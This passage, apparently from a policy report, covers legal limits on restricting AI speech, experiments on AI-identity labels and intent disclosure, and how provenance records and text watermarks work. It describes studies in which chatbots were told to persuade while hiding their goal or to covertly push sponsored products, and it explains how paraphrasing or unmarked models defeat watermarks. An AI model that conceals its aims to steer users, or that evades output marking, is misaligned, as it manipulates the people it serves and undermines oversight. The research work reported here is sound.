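The First Amendment strongly protects private moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent back the cases on the Florida and Texas laws because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", as Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* quotes it. As a limit on this protection, the Congressional Research Service points to an older case in which a state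 could make a shopping centre admit students with pamphlets and petitions. Still, a platform could probably delete every AI-run account, and a state would have trouble forbidding or ordering it. Mei also thinks current doctrine leads there, but regrets it because the First Amendment becomes "a generalized veto on governance itself" if courts treat every moderation choice as protected editing.

Officials may therefore be tempted to use threats to suppress speech that they cannot restrict by law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that governments may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech, and let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop the group because of its views. Weeks later, the Court ruled on *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and five social media users complained that federal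 officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* reports that the Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, meaning they could not seek the court order they wanted. The majority therefore did not decide where persuasion ends and coercion begins. Alito (2024), in *Murthy Dissent*, wrote that officials had plainly crossed that line. The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026, and Standing for Freedom Center's *Government Censorship Case Ends With New Limits on Agency Pressure* reports that the settlement bars certain federal agencies from threatening platforms to suppress protected speech.

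AI companies already face similar pressure. Google's Gemma model had invented defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn. When a Google executive told a Senate hearing that language models sometimes make things up, she answered that Google should "shut it down". Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. Mchangama, in *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*, treats this as a warning of worse to come. But Google was also withdrawing a product that had defamed someone, and the *Murthy* ruling gives little help in distinguishing government pressure from a company's own decision to withdraw a harmful product.

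### What European law allows

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and "to receive and impart information and ideas", so it explicitly covers listeners as well as speakers. It also lists grounds for limiting this freedom, including national security, public safety and the rights of others. A state that restricts speech must show that a clear law authorised the restriction, that it served one of the listed aims, and that it was "necessary in a democratic society". To decide whether it was necessary, judges ask whether it met a pressing social need and was proportionate to that need. They weigh the severity of the penalty, the strength of the state's reasons and whether a milder measure would have worked.

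The European Convention on Human Rights has no near-automatic rule against laws that restrict speech because of its content. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, in a case brought by Animal Defenders International. The group could still campaign in newspapers, online and in the streets, and the majority accepted that the ban kept wealthy interests from buying up airtime. An American court would almost certainly have struck the ban down. European judges guard political speech closely, and since 1976 they have held that Article 10 covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But they ask whether a particular restriction was needed to meet a particular danger, so evidence about how well the alternatives work is part of the legal test.

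### Whether AI output is speech at all

No American court has definitively decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose son took his own life after conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News reported. She did not rule that the output was unprotected either. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, she also let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced. The case then settled.

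Other suits may force courts to decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output. OpenAI has invoked the amendment against a widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. That case was still in its early stages in July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* The same month, a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation claim by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements its AI had generated, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck's case doesn't depend on a new theory of machine speech, because the First Amendment doesn't protect defamation even when a person writes it. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that the same is true of incitement and true threats.

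Barthold argues that AI output should be protected because listeners have a right to information whatever its origin, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. He warns that if the output were not speech, a government could dictate what chatbots say about history or about the government itself. EFF, a digital rights group, adds that a chatbot's output often carries the expression of the user who gave it instructions.

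By contrast, Columbia Journalism Review cites an argument by the AI researcher Emily Bender and her co-authors that a language model combines words by probability, with no intent to communicate. In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a decision delegated to an AI still involves enough human choice to count as expression. Barthold calls a requirement of sufficient human choice unworkable.

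The dispute matters less for influence campaigns, because an operator who tells a thousand accounts to attack a tax bill has chosen the message and uses the software much like a printing press. The harder case is a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about the bill with arguments that no operator chose. The listener's claim is strongest in that case, because the listener asked for the answer.

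### The argument for restriction

Some writers think the existing tools are too weak. Chauvin, who disagrees with them, cites a proposal for criminal penalties on anyone who deliberately spreads falsehoods on social media for a foreign government, and another for regulating foreign platforms up to and including total bans. Applied to AI, the reasoning behind such proposals runs roughly as follows:

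1. AI campaigns can shift enough people to matter.
2. People cannot reliably resist them unaided.
3. Measures that leave every message available are too weak.
4. Any sufficient measure must suppress messages for their content or source.

Therefore, defending a population against AI influence requires restricting speech.

Chauvin disputes the claim that AI campaigns shift enough people to matter, citing evidence that propaganda mostly fails. The evidence covers the Russian campaign of 2016, foreign efforts in 2024 that "failed to achieve measurable results", and three operations using generative AI that Microsoft found had almost no impact. Few people see such material, and those who do tend to agree with it already. This is good evidence about posts from fake accounts but weaker evidence about conversation, since Chauvin wrote before the largest chatbot experiments. Those experiments, however,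 don't show how a campaign would reach enough people. On present evidence, the claim is plausible for a close election or a chatbot with a very large audience, but unproven for an ordinary campaign.

Defenders of the second premise can point out that participants in the persuasion experiments could barely tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones. In a 2025 speech summarised in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety*, Inyoung Cheong suggests that a public dependent on about seven AI companies may be a "captive audience" to them. Courts already protect audiences that cannot escape a speaker. If the public is one, it would have a right to form its views free from manipulation, which could justify some regulation.

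American courts assume the opposite, that adults can judge what they hear. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case about a man who drowned after a coal operator taunted him into jumping into a flooded trench. The court held that an adult in full possession of his faculties can accept or reject what he hears. This is a presumption about responsibility rather than a psychological finding, and the experiments give some reason to doubt it. But someone who changes their mind after hearing mostly accurate facts has not necessarily failed to resist anything. The premise that people cannot resist persuasion unaided would also apply to human speakers, since canvassers and debaters changed people's minds in the same experiments, though less. If the public cannot be trusted to hear arguments, it is hard to see why it should be trusted to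 vote. Even if people do need help, it could take the form of a warning or a second opinion.

Much of the disagreement over the third premise comes from the word "sufficient". If a sufficient defence must stop AI influence, then labels, corrections and posting delays fall short, but so do bans. Chauvin cites evidence that outlawing foreign propaganda does little to change beliefs in the long run, because other suppliers replace the banned ones. No free society has ever required its defences against human propaganda to meet that standard.

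If a sufficient defence only has to make influence harder and rarer, whether the premise is true depends on how much each milder measure achieves. Nobody can settle that by reasoning alone. In the earlier illustration, a campaign that reached 1% of voters shifted the electorate by 0.12 points. A measure that halved the campaign's reach would cut the shift to 0.06 points. That might be ample protection in a race decided by five points but useless in one decided by a few hundred votes.

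The fourth premise leaves out conduct, such as running thousands of accounts under false names. Its term "source" also covers both where a message comes from and whether the sender uses a false identity. The Post Office in *Lamont* held back mail because it came from communist countries, which is close to punishing a viewpoint. A rule against false identity applies equally to a Russian agency and a local business, and either could publish the same words under its own name. Removing accounts that break this rule still restricts speech in the broad sense, since fewer people see the messages, but it is not censorship, because the content played no part in the decision. Someone could therefore accept that defence requires restricting speech but deny that it requires censorship.

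### Flooding, machines and the cost of restriction

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, doubts that restricting one speaker always means less speech overall. *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, his 2017 essay for the Knight Institute, argues that free speech law developed when speech was scarce and listeners had attention to spare. Attention is now scarce, and anyone who wants to silence a critic can drown them out with other material or set a crowd of hostile accounts on them until they give up. On this view, the operator of an AI swarm is silencing others, and limiting the swarm may let more people be heard.

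Wu is right that fake accounts take attention from real ones, and his point counts against treating every restriction as a loss for free speech. But it is easy to abuse, because a genuine mass protest also drowns people out, and a government that dislikes the protest will be quick to call it a flood. The difference is how many people are behind the messages. Flooding is therefore a good argument for limiting volume and false identity, but it gives much less support to removing opinions.

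A related view is that accounts run by machines have no claim to an audience. "Speech" in the argument's conclusion could mean a person's speech or the output of software that nobody is watching. If no human wrote, read or approved a post, deleting it doesn't silence anyone in the way that deleting a citizen's post does. Mei replies that people design the system, prompt it and read its output, so humans are always involved to some degree. That gives the operator an interest in publishing, and readers an interest in finding the material if they want it. Neither interest amounts to a right to pose as a neighbour in a stranger's feed. The view is much less convincing when applied to a chatbot that someone has chosen to consult, and a careless rule would also restrict people who use AI to write in a second language.

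Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, objects to restriction even where it might work. In *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, he contrasts "User Empowerment", which punishes fraud and harassment by people who use AI, with "Preemptive Safetyism", which blocks some content before anyone can create it. He worries about who would hold that power. Chinese rules make the DeepSeek chatbot avoid topics such as Tiananmen, even for users in the West. For much of 2024, Google limited what its Gemini chatbot would say about Narendra Modi, after India's government accused the company of breaking the law over an unflattering answer. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials, though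 41% put protecting people from misinformation ahead of free speech.

Chauvin adds a moral objection that applies whether or not propaganda works. He argues that a government that decides what adults may hear treats them as unable to judge for themselves, and wrongs them even if the banned message was worthless. He accepts disclosure rules because they give listeners more information to judge with. Both writers make a strong case against letting officials choose which opinions people see. Their examples are much less relevant to a cap on posting rates or a ban on fake crowds. Those rules give officials fewer chances to favour a side, though someone still has to decide whom to investigate first.

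## Labels that say a message comes from AI, and labels that say what it wants

Labels are among the mildest defences against AI influence because they add information about a message without removing it. An AI-identity label is a notice that a message comes from an AI or that a conversation partner is one, with no mention of its purpose. Intent disclosure is a notice of what an AI's operator has told it to achieve, and on whose behalf. Suppose a restaurant owners' association has a chatbot text voters about a tax bill. An AI-identity label would read "You are chatting with an AI". An intent disclosure would add that the association is paying for the chatbot and has told it to turn people against the bill. Lawmakers have mostly required AI-identity labels, but in the only experiment to compare the two directly, intent disclosure weakened persuasion and the AI-identity label did not.

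### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) also lists deepfakes and AI-written or AI-altered text published on matters of public interest as material that needs clear labels. The "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system to make the material, must add these labels. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026). Separately, Article 50 requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce.

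The exemptions are broad. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or had editorial control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A party that has an AI draft a thousand leaflets can therefore avoid the label by having staff read and approve them. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Spellchecking, grammar correction and colour adjustment generally don't count as AI manipulation. The Act's exemption for personal use also applies, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) points out that it could cover a large share of the people who post AI material on social media.

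The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties on deepfakes, published text and machine-readable marks. It does not cover the chatbot notice, which the Commission covers in separate guidelines. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that signatories promise to put an icon or label where people will notice it under normal conditions, embed it in the content where possible, and keep up internal checks. The Commission offers a common EU icon that anyone may use.

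None of these duties requires anyone to disclose a message's purpose. A chatbot that a political party has instructed to win votes meets Article 50's requirement if its users know it is a chatbot.

### Testing the two notices side by side

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their experiment to test the thinking behind the chatbot rule, and ran it in the week before Article 50 took effect. All 1,500 participants talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy using facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The researchers presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

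One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then banners above and below the chat throughout the conversation. The third group's card and banners also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Their card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal.

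Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position when there was no notice, 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI, and 6.3 points when a fuller notice disclosed its intent. The AI label made no detectable difference, while the fuller notice roughly halved the effect.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so the researchers used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that any difference smaller than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The data ruled out both a reduction and an increase of at least that size. The best estimate of the label's effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to +2. The label might still reduce persuasion by a point or two, up to about a sixth of the total, but a large protective effect is very unlikely.

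People had not overlooked the label, because 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. The likelier explanation is that it gave them no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said they had been talking with an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group misremembered seeing a label.

People who read the chatbot's instructions argued more with the chatbot in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They did not become significantly angrier. They also did not avoid persuasion by leaving early, since they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. The notice reduced estimated persuasion on all 60 issues, and there was no evidence that it worked better on people who initially opposed the policy.

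This is strong evidence that a notice can weaken a chatbot's influence without removing any of its text. But the notice disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to conceal the goal, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something would make most people wary. An open campaign would have no such orders to disclose, so its notice might have less effect. The effect could also fade once people have seen the same notice many times, as many have with cookie banners. But a notice might protect people better outside the laboratory, where they can leave the conversation as soon as they have read it.

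The remaining 6.3 points are less of a problem than they may look, because someone who knows a chatbot's goal and instructions and still finds its evidence convincing has not been manipulated by concealment. They may still believe something false, however, and the experiment did not test whether the notice helped people reject the chatbot's false claims in particular.

### When people do not know that an AI is involved

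If AI-identity labels fail only because people already know whether a message comes from AI, they should work better where the source is unclear. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, using AI-written messages on four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about its source.

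Without a label, 31% thought the author was an AI, 39% thought it was human and the others were unsure. With the AI label, about 95% believed that an AI had written the message. The messages moved views by 9.7 points on average, and the labelled and unlabelled versions differed by only 0.1 points. Even a label that people believe may do little when the message consists of evidence. However, the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand, and the label described the author flatteringly as an "expert AI model". They also collected the data in 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

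A conversation can work much the same way. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o try to argue 955 people out of conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points whether the researchers called the chatbot an AI or an "expert".

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found otherwise. A chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that they were talking with a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human one. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to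 be less defensive with a machine, but participants saw the AI as less neutral. The topic or growing suspicion of chatbots may explain the difference from the earlier result. The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have exaggerated the human label's effect, although those people resembled the rest in most respects.

No group in the COVID-19 experiment talked with an unlabelled chatbot, so the experiment cannot show what adding a label would achieve. It does suggest that an AI can become more persuasive by posing as a person, which is a good reason to forbid AIs from doing so, particularly swarm accounts that claim to be neighbours or nurses. The chatbots in the experiment were arguing against falsehoods, so it also shows that such a rule would weaken helpful persuasion along with harmful persuasion.

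### "Sponsored" labels in a chatbot's advice

The "Sponsored" label is advertising's form of intent disclosure. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested it on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were "sponsored". Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page that placed those books near the top, 26.8% with a chatbot that only listed them first, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to push them.

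In another group, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote certain products and marked each of those products "Sponsored". People still chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the researchers did not run an equivalence test, so the label may have had a modest effect.

The label made the steering somewhat easier to see. The researchers asked people whether the chatbot had favoured any products and, if so, which ones, then scored the share of their answers that were correct, giving zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. The average was 17.9% without the label and 35.1% with it, so most of the steering still went unrecognised. When the researchers told the chatbot to be subtle, detection fell to 9.5%, but its success rate at steering people also fell, to 40.7%.

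A notice of purpose therefore halved persuasion about policies but barely changed which books people chose. One reason may be that people see "Sponsored" every day and have learned to ignore it. The word also doesn't describe how the chatbot will behave, whereas the political notice quoted the chatbot's instructions. And a promoted novel may be good, so a shopper has less reason to resist. That last explanation cannot fully account for the result, because after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points, even among those who had seen the labels all along. Many people seem to have seen the word without taking in what it meant. A law that required disclosure but let companies choose the wording could easily lead to notices like this.

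### Labels in a feed

People scrolling through a feed see hundreds of posts from sources they know little about. The usual worry is that they will believe something false, rather than that a persistent advocate will persuade them. Labels that identify a post as coming from AI do have an effect here, but it is often unhelpful.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, an AI label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.7 percentage points, while labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.3. The AI label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and for headlines written by people and by ChatGPT. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.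 When the researchers explained that the AI had only polished a journalist's text, the label had no detectable effect.

Doubt about a text does not necessarily weaken its influence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. A note saying that ChatGPT had produced the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but did not change how many supported it.

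Labels might be more useful on images, because a fabricated photograph looks like evidence of an event. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans real examples of misleading AI images. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, about a seventh of the typical spread between people, and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. However, applying the "manipulated" label requires someone to judge whether an image's content is misleading, whereas the AI label only requires knowing how the image was made.

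Those experiments could not show what labels do to honest posts, because every image in them was misleading. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, mixed true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images and showed them to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Labels slightly helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, which they correctly judged to be false 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images, and made them more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. People who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none.

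Participants apparently used the label as a shortcut, judging labelled items false and unlabelled ones true. Altay and Gilardi had looked for the same effect on unlabelled headlines and not found it. The images may explain the difference, but neither result is strong enough to settle the question. If people do infer that unlabelled posts are genuine, a labelling system that misses many fakes could leave them worse off than no system.

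Platforms currently fail to label most deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts on sensitive topics from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts examine 500. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified carried a label from the platform, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, the largest platforms are expected to reduce serious risks to public debate and elections. The act lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one way to do this, but does not strictly require them.

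### What labels do to legitimate speech

Labeling a message restricts its speaker far less than deleting it. The message stays available, readers can ignore the label, and correcting a wrong label is easier than regaining a lost audience. But a compulsory label still forces people to say something they might not choose to say, and the headline experiments show that it reduces an article's credibility even when the article is accurate, or when a person wrote it alone and a detector mislabeled it. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

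The burden of labelling falls most heavily on people who have an ordinary reason to use AI, such as a small charity that cannot afford an illustrator. EU law spares them in part by exempting minor edits. More precise wording would also help, because a single badge cannot distinguish "AI corrected the grammar" from "AI wrote this", and people stopped penalising headlines once they knew the AI had only improved the style.

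Identifying content as AI-made can also lead to its removal. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined the EU's public database of platform moderation decisions, which held about 153 million entries under "synthetic media" by late April 2026. About 85% recorded removals, 12% recorded demotions (reduced reach), and fewer than 1% recorded labels. These figures do not show that platforms removed posts for being AI-made, because the category describes the material and not the reason for the decision. The database may also miss many labels. Still, we should not assume that a company that can detect AI content will only label it. Sekwenz argues that users need an explanation for each label and a way to challenge it. She also notes that politicians may dismiss authentic recordings as AI-generated, which becomes easier once the public expects fakes everywhere.

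Disclosing a chatbot's intent can also turn people against the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The AI-identity label had neither effect. A health ministry that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction. The reaction in the study was partly fair, because the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its goal. Nobody has tested how people react to a campaign that is open about its goal from the start.

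The label's wording also matters for free speech. If an official had to decide whether a chatbot was "manipulative", the label would carry the government's opinion of the campaign. Quoting the operator's instructions avoids this and lets readers judge for themselves.

### Naming the sponsor and the purpose

The EU already requires something close to intent disclosure for political advertising. Under Regulation 2024/900, political advertisements must be labeled as political and name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose the audience, viewers must also be told the main criteria and the reasons for them. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose its approach as a better model for chatbots than labels about how content was made.

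If the rule were extended to chatbots, the notice would have to name the sponsor and also state the position the chatbot has been instructed to promote, preferably in the operator's own words. People can usually tell a poster's aim by reading it, but a chatbot can sound like a neutral adviser for ten minutes. Someone would also have to decide which chatbots count as political, which would make the rule depend partly on content. A broad definition could include a union's helpline or a church's question-and-answer service. A rule for any chatbot instructed to change users' opinions, whatever the subject, would avoid much of this difficulty and would also cover commercial persuasion.

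The greatest weakness of intent disclosure is that it relies on the operator to tell the truth. Fines can work on parties, companies and registered campaign groups, which have money and reputations to lose. But a foreign intelligence service running a downloaded model on its own computers will leave the notice out or write a false one. Widespread honest disclosure could even help such a service if people came to assume that a chatbot without a notice had no agenda, much as some participants seemed to trust unlabelled photographs. None of these experiments tested this.

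Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the instructions stored on the operator's server. A company that rents out its model could also make the comparison, since the instructions pass through its systems. Neither check works if nobody has found the operator. The instructions also wouldn't show everything about a chatbot whose developer had already trained it to persuade or to favour one side. For the general-purpose chatbots that people choose to consult, an honest notice might have to describe the training too, and no one has yet worked out how to fit that on a card that people can read in ten seconds.

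## Watermarks and signed records of where content came from

A label protects readers only if the person publishing a message attaches it honestly. Provenance records and watermarks are meant to avoid that weakness by having the camera or AI system mark content when producing it. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states how, when and with what tool someone made or edited the file. A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual pattern that an AI system adds to its output so that software can recognise it later.

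Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks in AI output, has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally calls for both a signed record and a watermark in images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry attached data, so it needs only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

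### Signed records, from camera to feed

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, photo-editing software and AI companies all use it. Suppose a photographer covers a protest with a camera that supports it:

1. **Capture.** The camera writes a record of the device, the time and sometimes the place. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image.
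2. **Signature.** The camera signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. A certificate ties the key to the camera's manufacturer.
3. **Edit history.** When the photographer crops the picture, the editing software adds a second record that describes the crop and refers back to the first. It then calculates a new hash and signs again.
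4. **Checking.** A viewer's software recalculates the hash, tests the signatures and looks for the certificates on a list of trusted issuers. If everything matches, nobody has changed the file since the last signature.

An AI company can sign its system's output in the same way. Files that Claude makes carry a note that Claude made or processed them. The note contains nothing that identifies the user, and Anthropic offers a free tool that reads it. The Code encourages companies to add the name of the system, the time and the type of edit.

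A valid record shows who signed a file and that the file has not been changed since, but not that the picture is truthful. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a staged scene.

Records are also easy to lose, because they sit beside the image data instead of inside it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. Social media platforms commonly compress uploaded pictures, which discards the record unless the platform takes steps to preserve it. The Code directs AI companies not to deliberately strip records from files their systems process, and to prohibit users from doing so. Protection is weakest on platforms and search engines, where most people see the pictures, because the Code only "encourages" these services to preserve records.

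In the audit described earlier, platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that experts identified, so little marking currently reaches viewers. The audit does not show how often stripped records were the cause, because a label may be missing if the platform discarded the record, kept it but did not display it, or never received one. The Code also asks for a watermark in the image because a pattern in the pixels can survive a screenshot that destroys the record.

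### The arithmetic of a text watermark

The textbook way to watermark text is the "green list", which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) restates. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the green tokens' scores, so the model picks them more often. Because the lists change with the preceding text, no word is permanently favoured.

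A detector that has the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens by luck. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number, so z measures how many standard deviations the count lies above chance.

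Suppose half the vocabulary is green and, for simplicity, each word is one token. An unmarked 200-word article would have 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so an article with 130 has a z-score of about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked article in 50,000 would score that high. A 40-word post with 26 green words has the same green share, 65%, but its z-score is only about 1.9. About one unmarked post in 25 would score at least that high, so a platform that flagged every such post would wrongly flag some 40,000 of every million posts written by people.

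At a constant green share of 65%, z equals 0.3 times the square root of the length, so a text needs about 180 words to reach a score of 4. A 40-word post would need 33 green words to reach the same score. A larger bonus could produce that many, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that a large bonus makes the writing worse. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the formula produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts, and offers an exact test for a modified version of the scheme.

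Influence campaigns on social media work largely through short posts, where this evidence is weakest. An investigator could partly solve this by pooling posts. Five 40-word posts with 26 green words each together have 130 green words in 200, the same as the article. But the investigator would first have to suspect that the posts belong together, and then get the company with the key to test them. The posts might also have no watermark, because the Code does not require one in very short texts.

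Logging would work better than watermarking on short posts. Under the Code, AI companies may optionally keep records of their output and compare suspicious text against them. A match on all 40 words of a post would be strong evidence that the company's AI wrote it, even though a watermark in the same post would be too faint to detect. However, the company has to store what its users generate, including private letters and drafts, so the Code attaches privacy conditions and gives users control over what the company keeps.

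### Paraphrase and models that add no mark

Rewriting weakens a watermark by replacing marked words with unmarked ones. If someone rewords half of the 200-word article, about 65 of the 100 remaining original words will be green, along with about 50 of the 100 new ones. The total is then 115, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.1. The true score would be even lower, because each new word also changes the green list for what follows. Raschka, an AI researcher, points out that a language model without a watermark can do the rewriting. The text might get worse, since the rewriter doesn't know which words carry the pattern and has to change many of them, but that may be acceptable to a campaign that needs a thousand passable posts.

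An operator can also avoid the watermark from the start. Software adds it while the model is choosing words, so whoever runs a downloaded model on their own computers decides whether to include it. Under the Code, the developer of a freely licensed model need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. Such an operator could use a model like the small downloadable one that researchers trained to be nearly as persuasive as a commercial model.

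Even honest companies that host downloadable models create a problem for detection. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with its own watermark key, so a reader checking a post would have to consult a hundred detectors. The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. This would help if all hundred companies took part, but it would not help with an operator who adds no watermark.

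The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that have signed the Code's section on marking. DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list, although the law applies to companies serving the EU market whether or not they sign. Text watermarks are therefore most likely to catch people who use a mainstream chatbot and don't try to hide it. That group includes some careless influence operators, but also most ordinary users.

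### Claude's watermark

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, making Claude the most closely watched test of Article 50(2) so far. The company applies the watermark worldwide and has been adding it to older models. On six of those older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings for how randomly the model chooses words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The green list makes some words more likely than the model would have made them, whereas SynthID-Text leaves the average probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the randomness used to choose each word.

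It does this through a kind of knockout tournament. The model draws candidate words according to its ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. In each round, the secret key and the last few words of the text determine a new random-looking number for each candidate, and the candidate with the higher number advances. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* explains that the numbers favour no word in the long run, so a word with a 70% chance still wins about 70% of the time.

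The detector recalculates the numbers for each word and averages them. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes the test for a version in which every number is 0 or 1. Text written without the key should average one half, like a series of coin tosses, while watermarked text should average more. With n tokens and m rounds, the score is

z = (average − ½) / √(1 / (4mn))

Length matters here too, but the green-list figures do not apply to Claude, because each word produces several numbers and Anthropic has not disclosed its settings.

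Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on short passages, and on factual text or code, where the model often has only one correct word to choose. A watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The absence of a watermark proves even less, since a person or another AI could have written the text, or a thorough rewrite could have removed the watermark.

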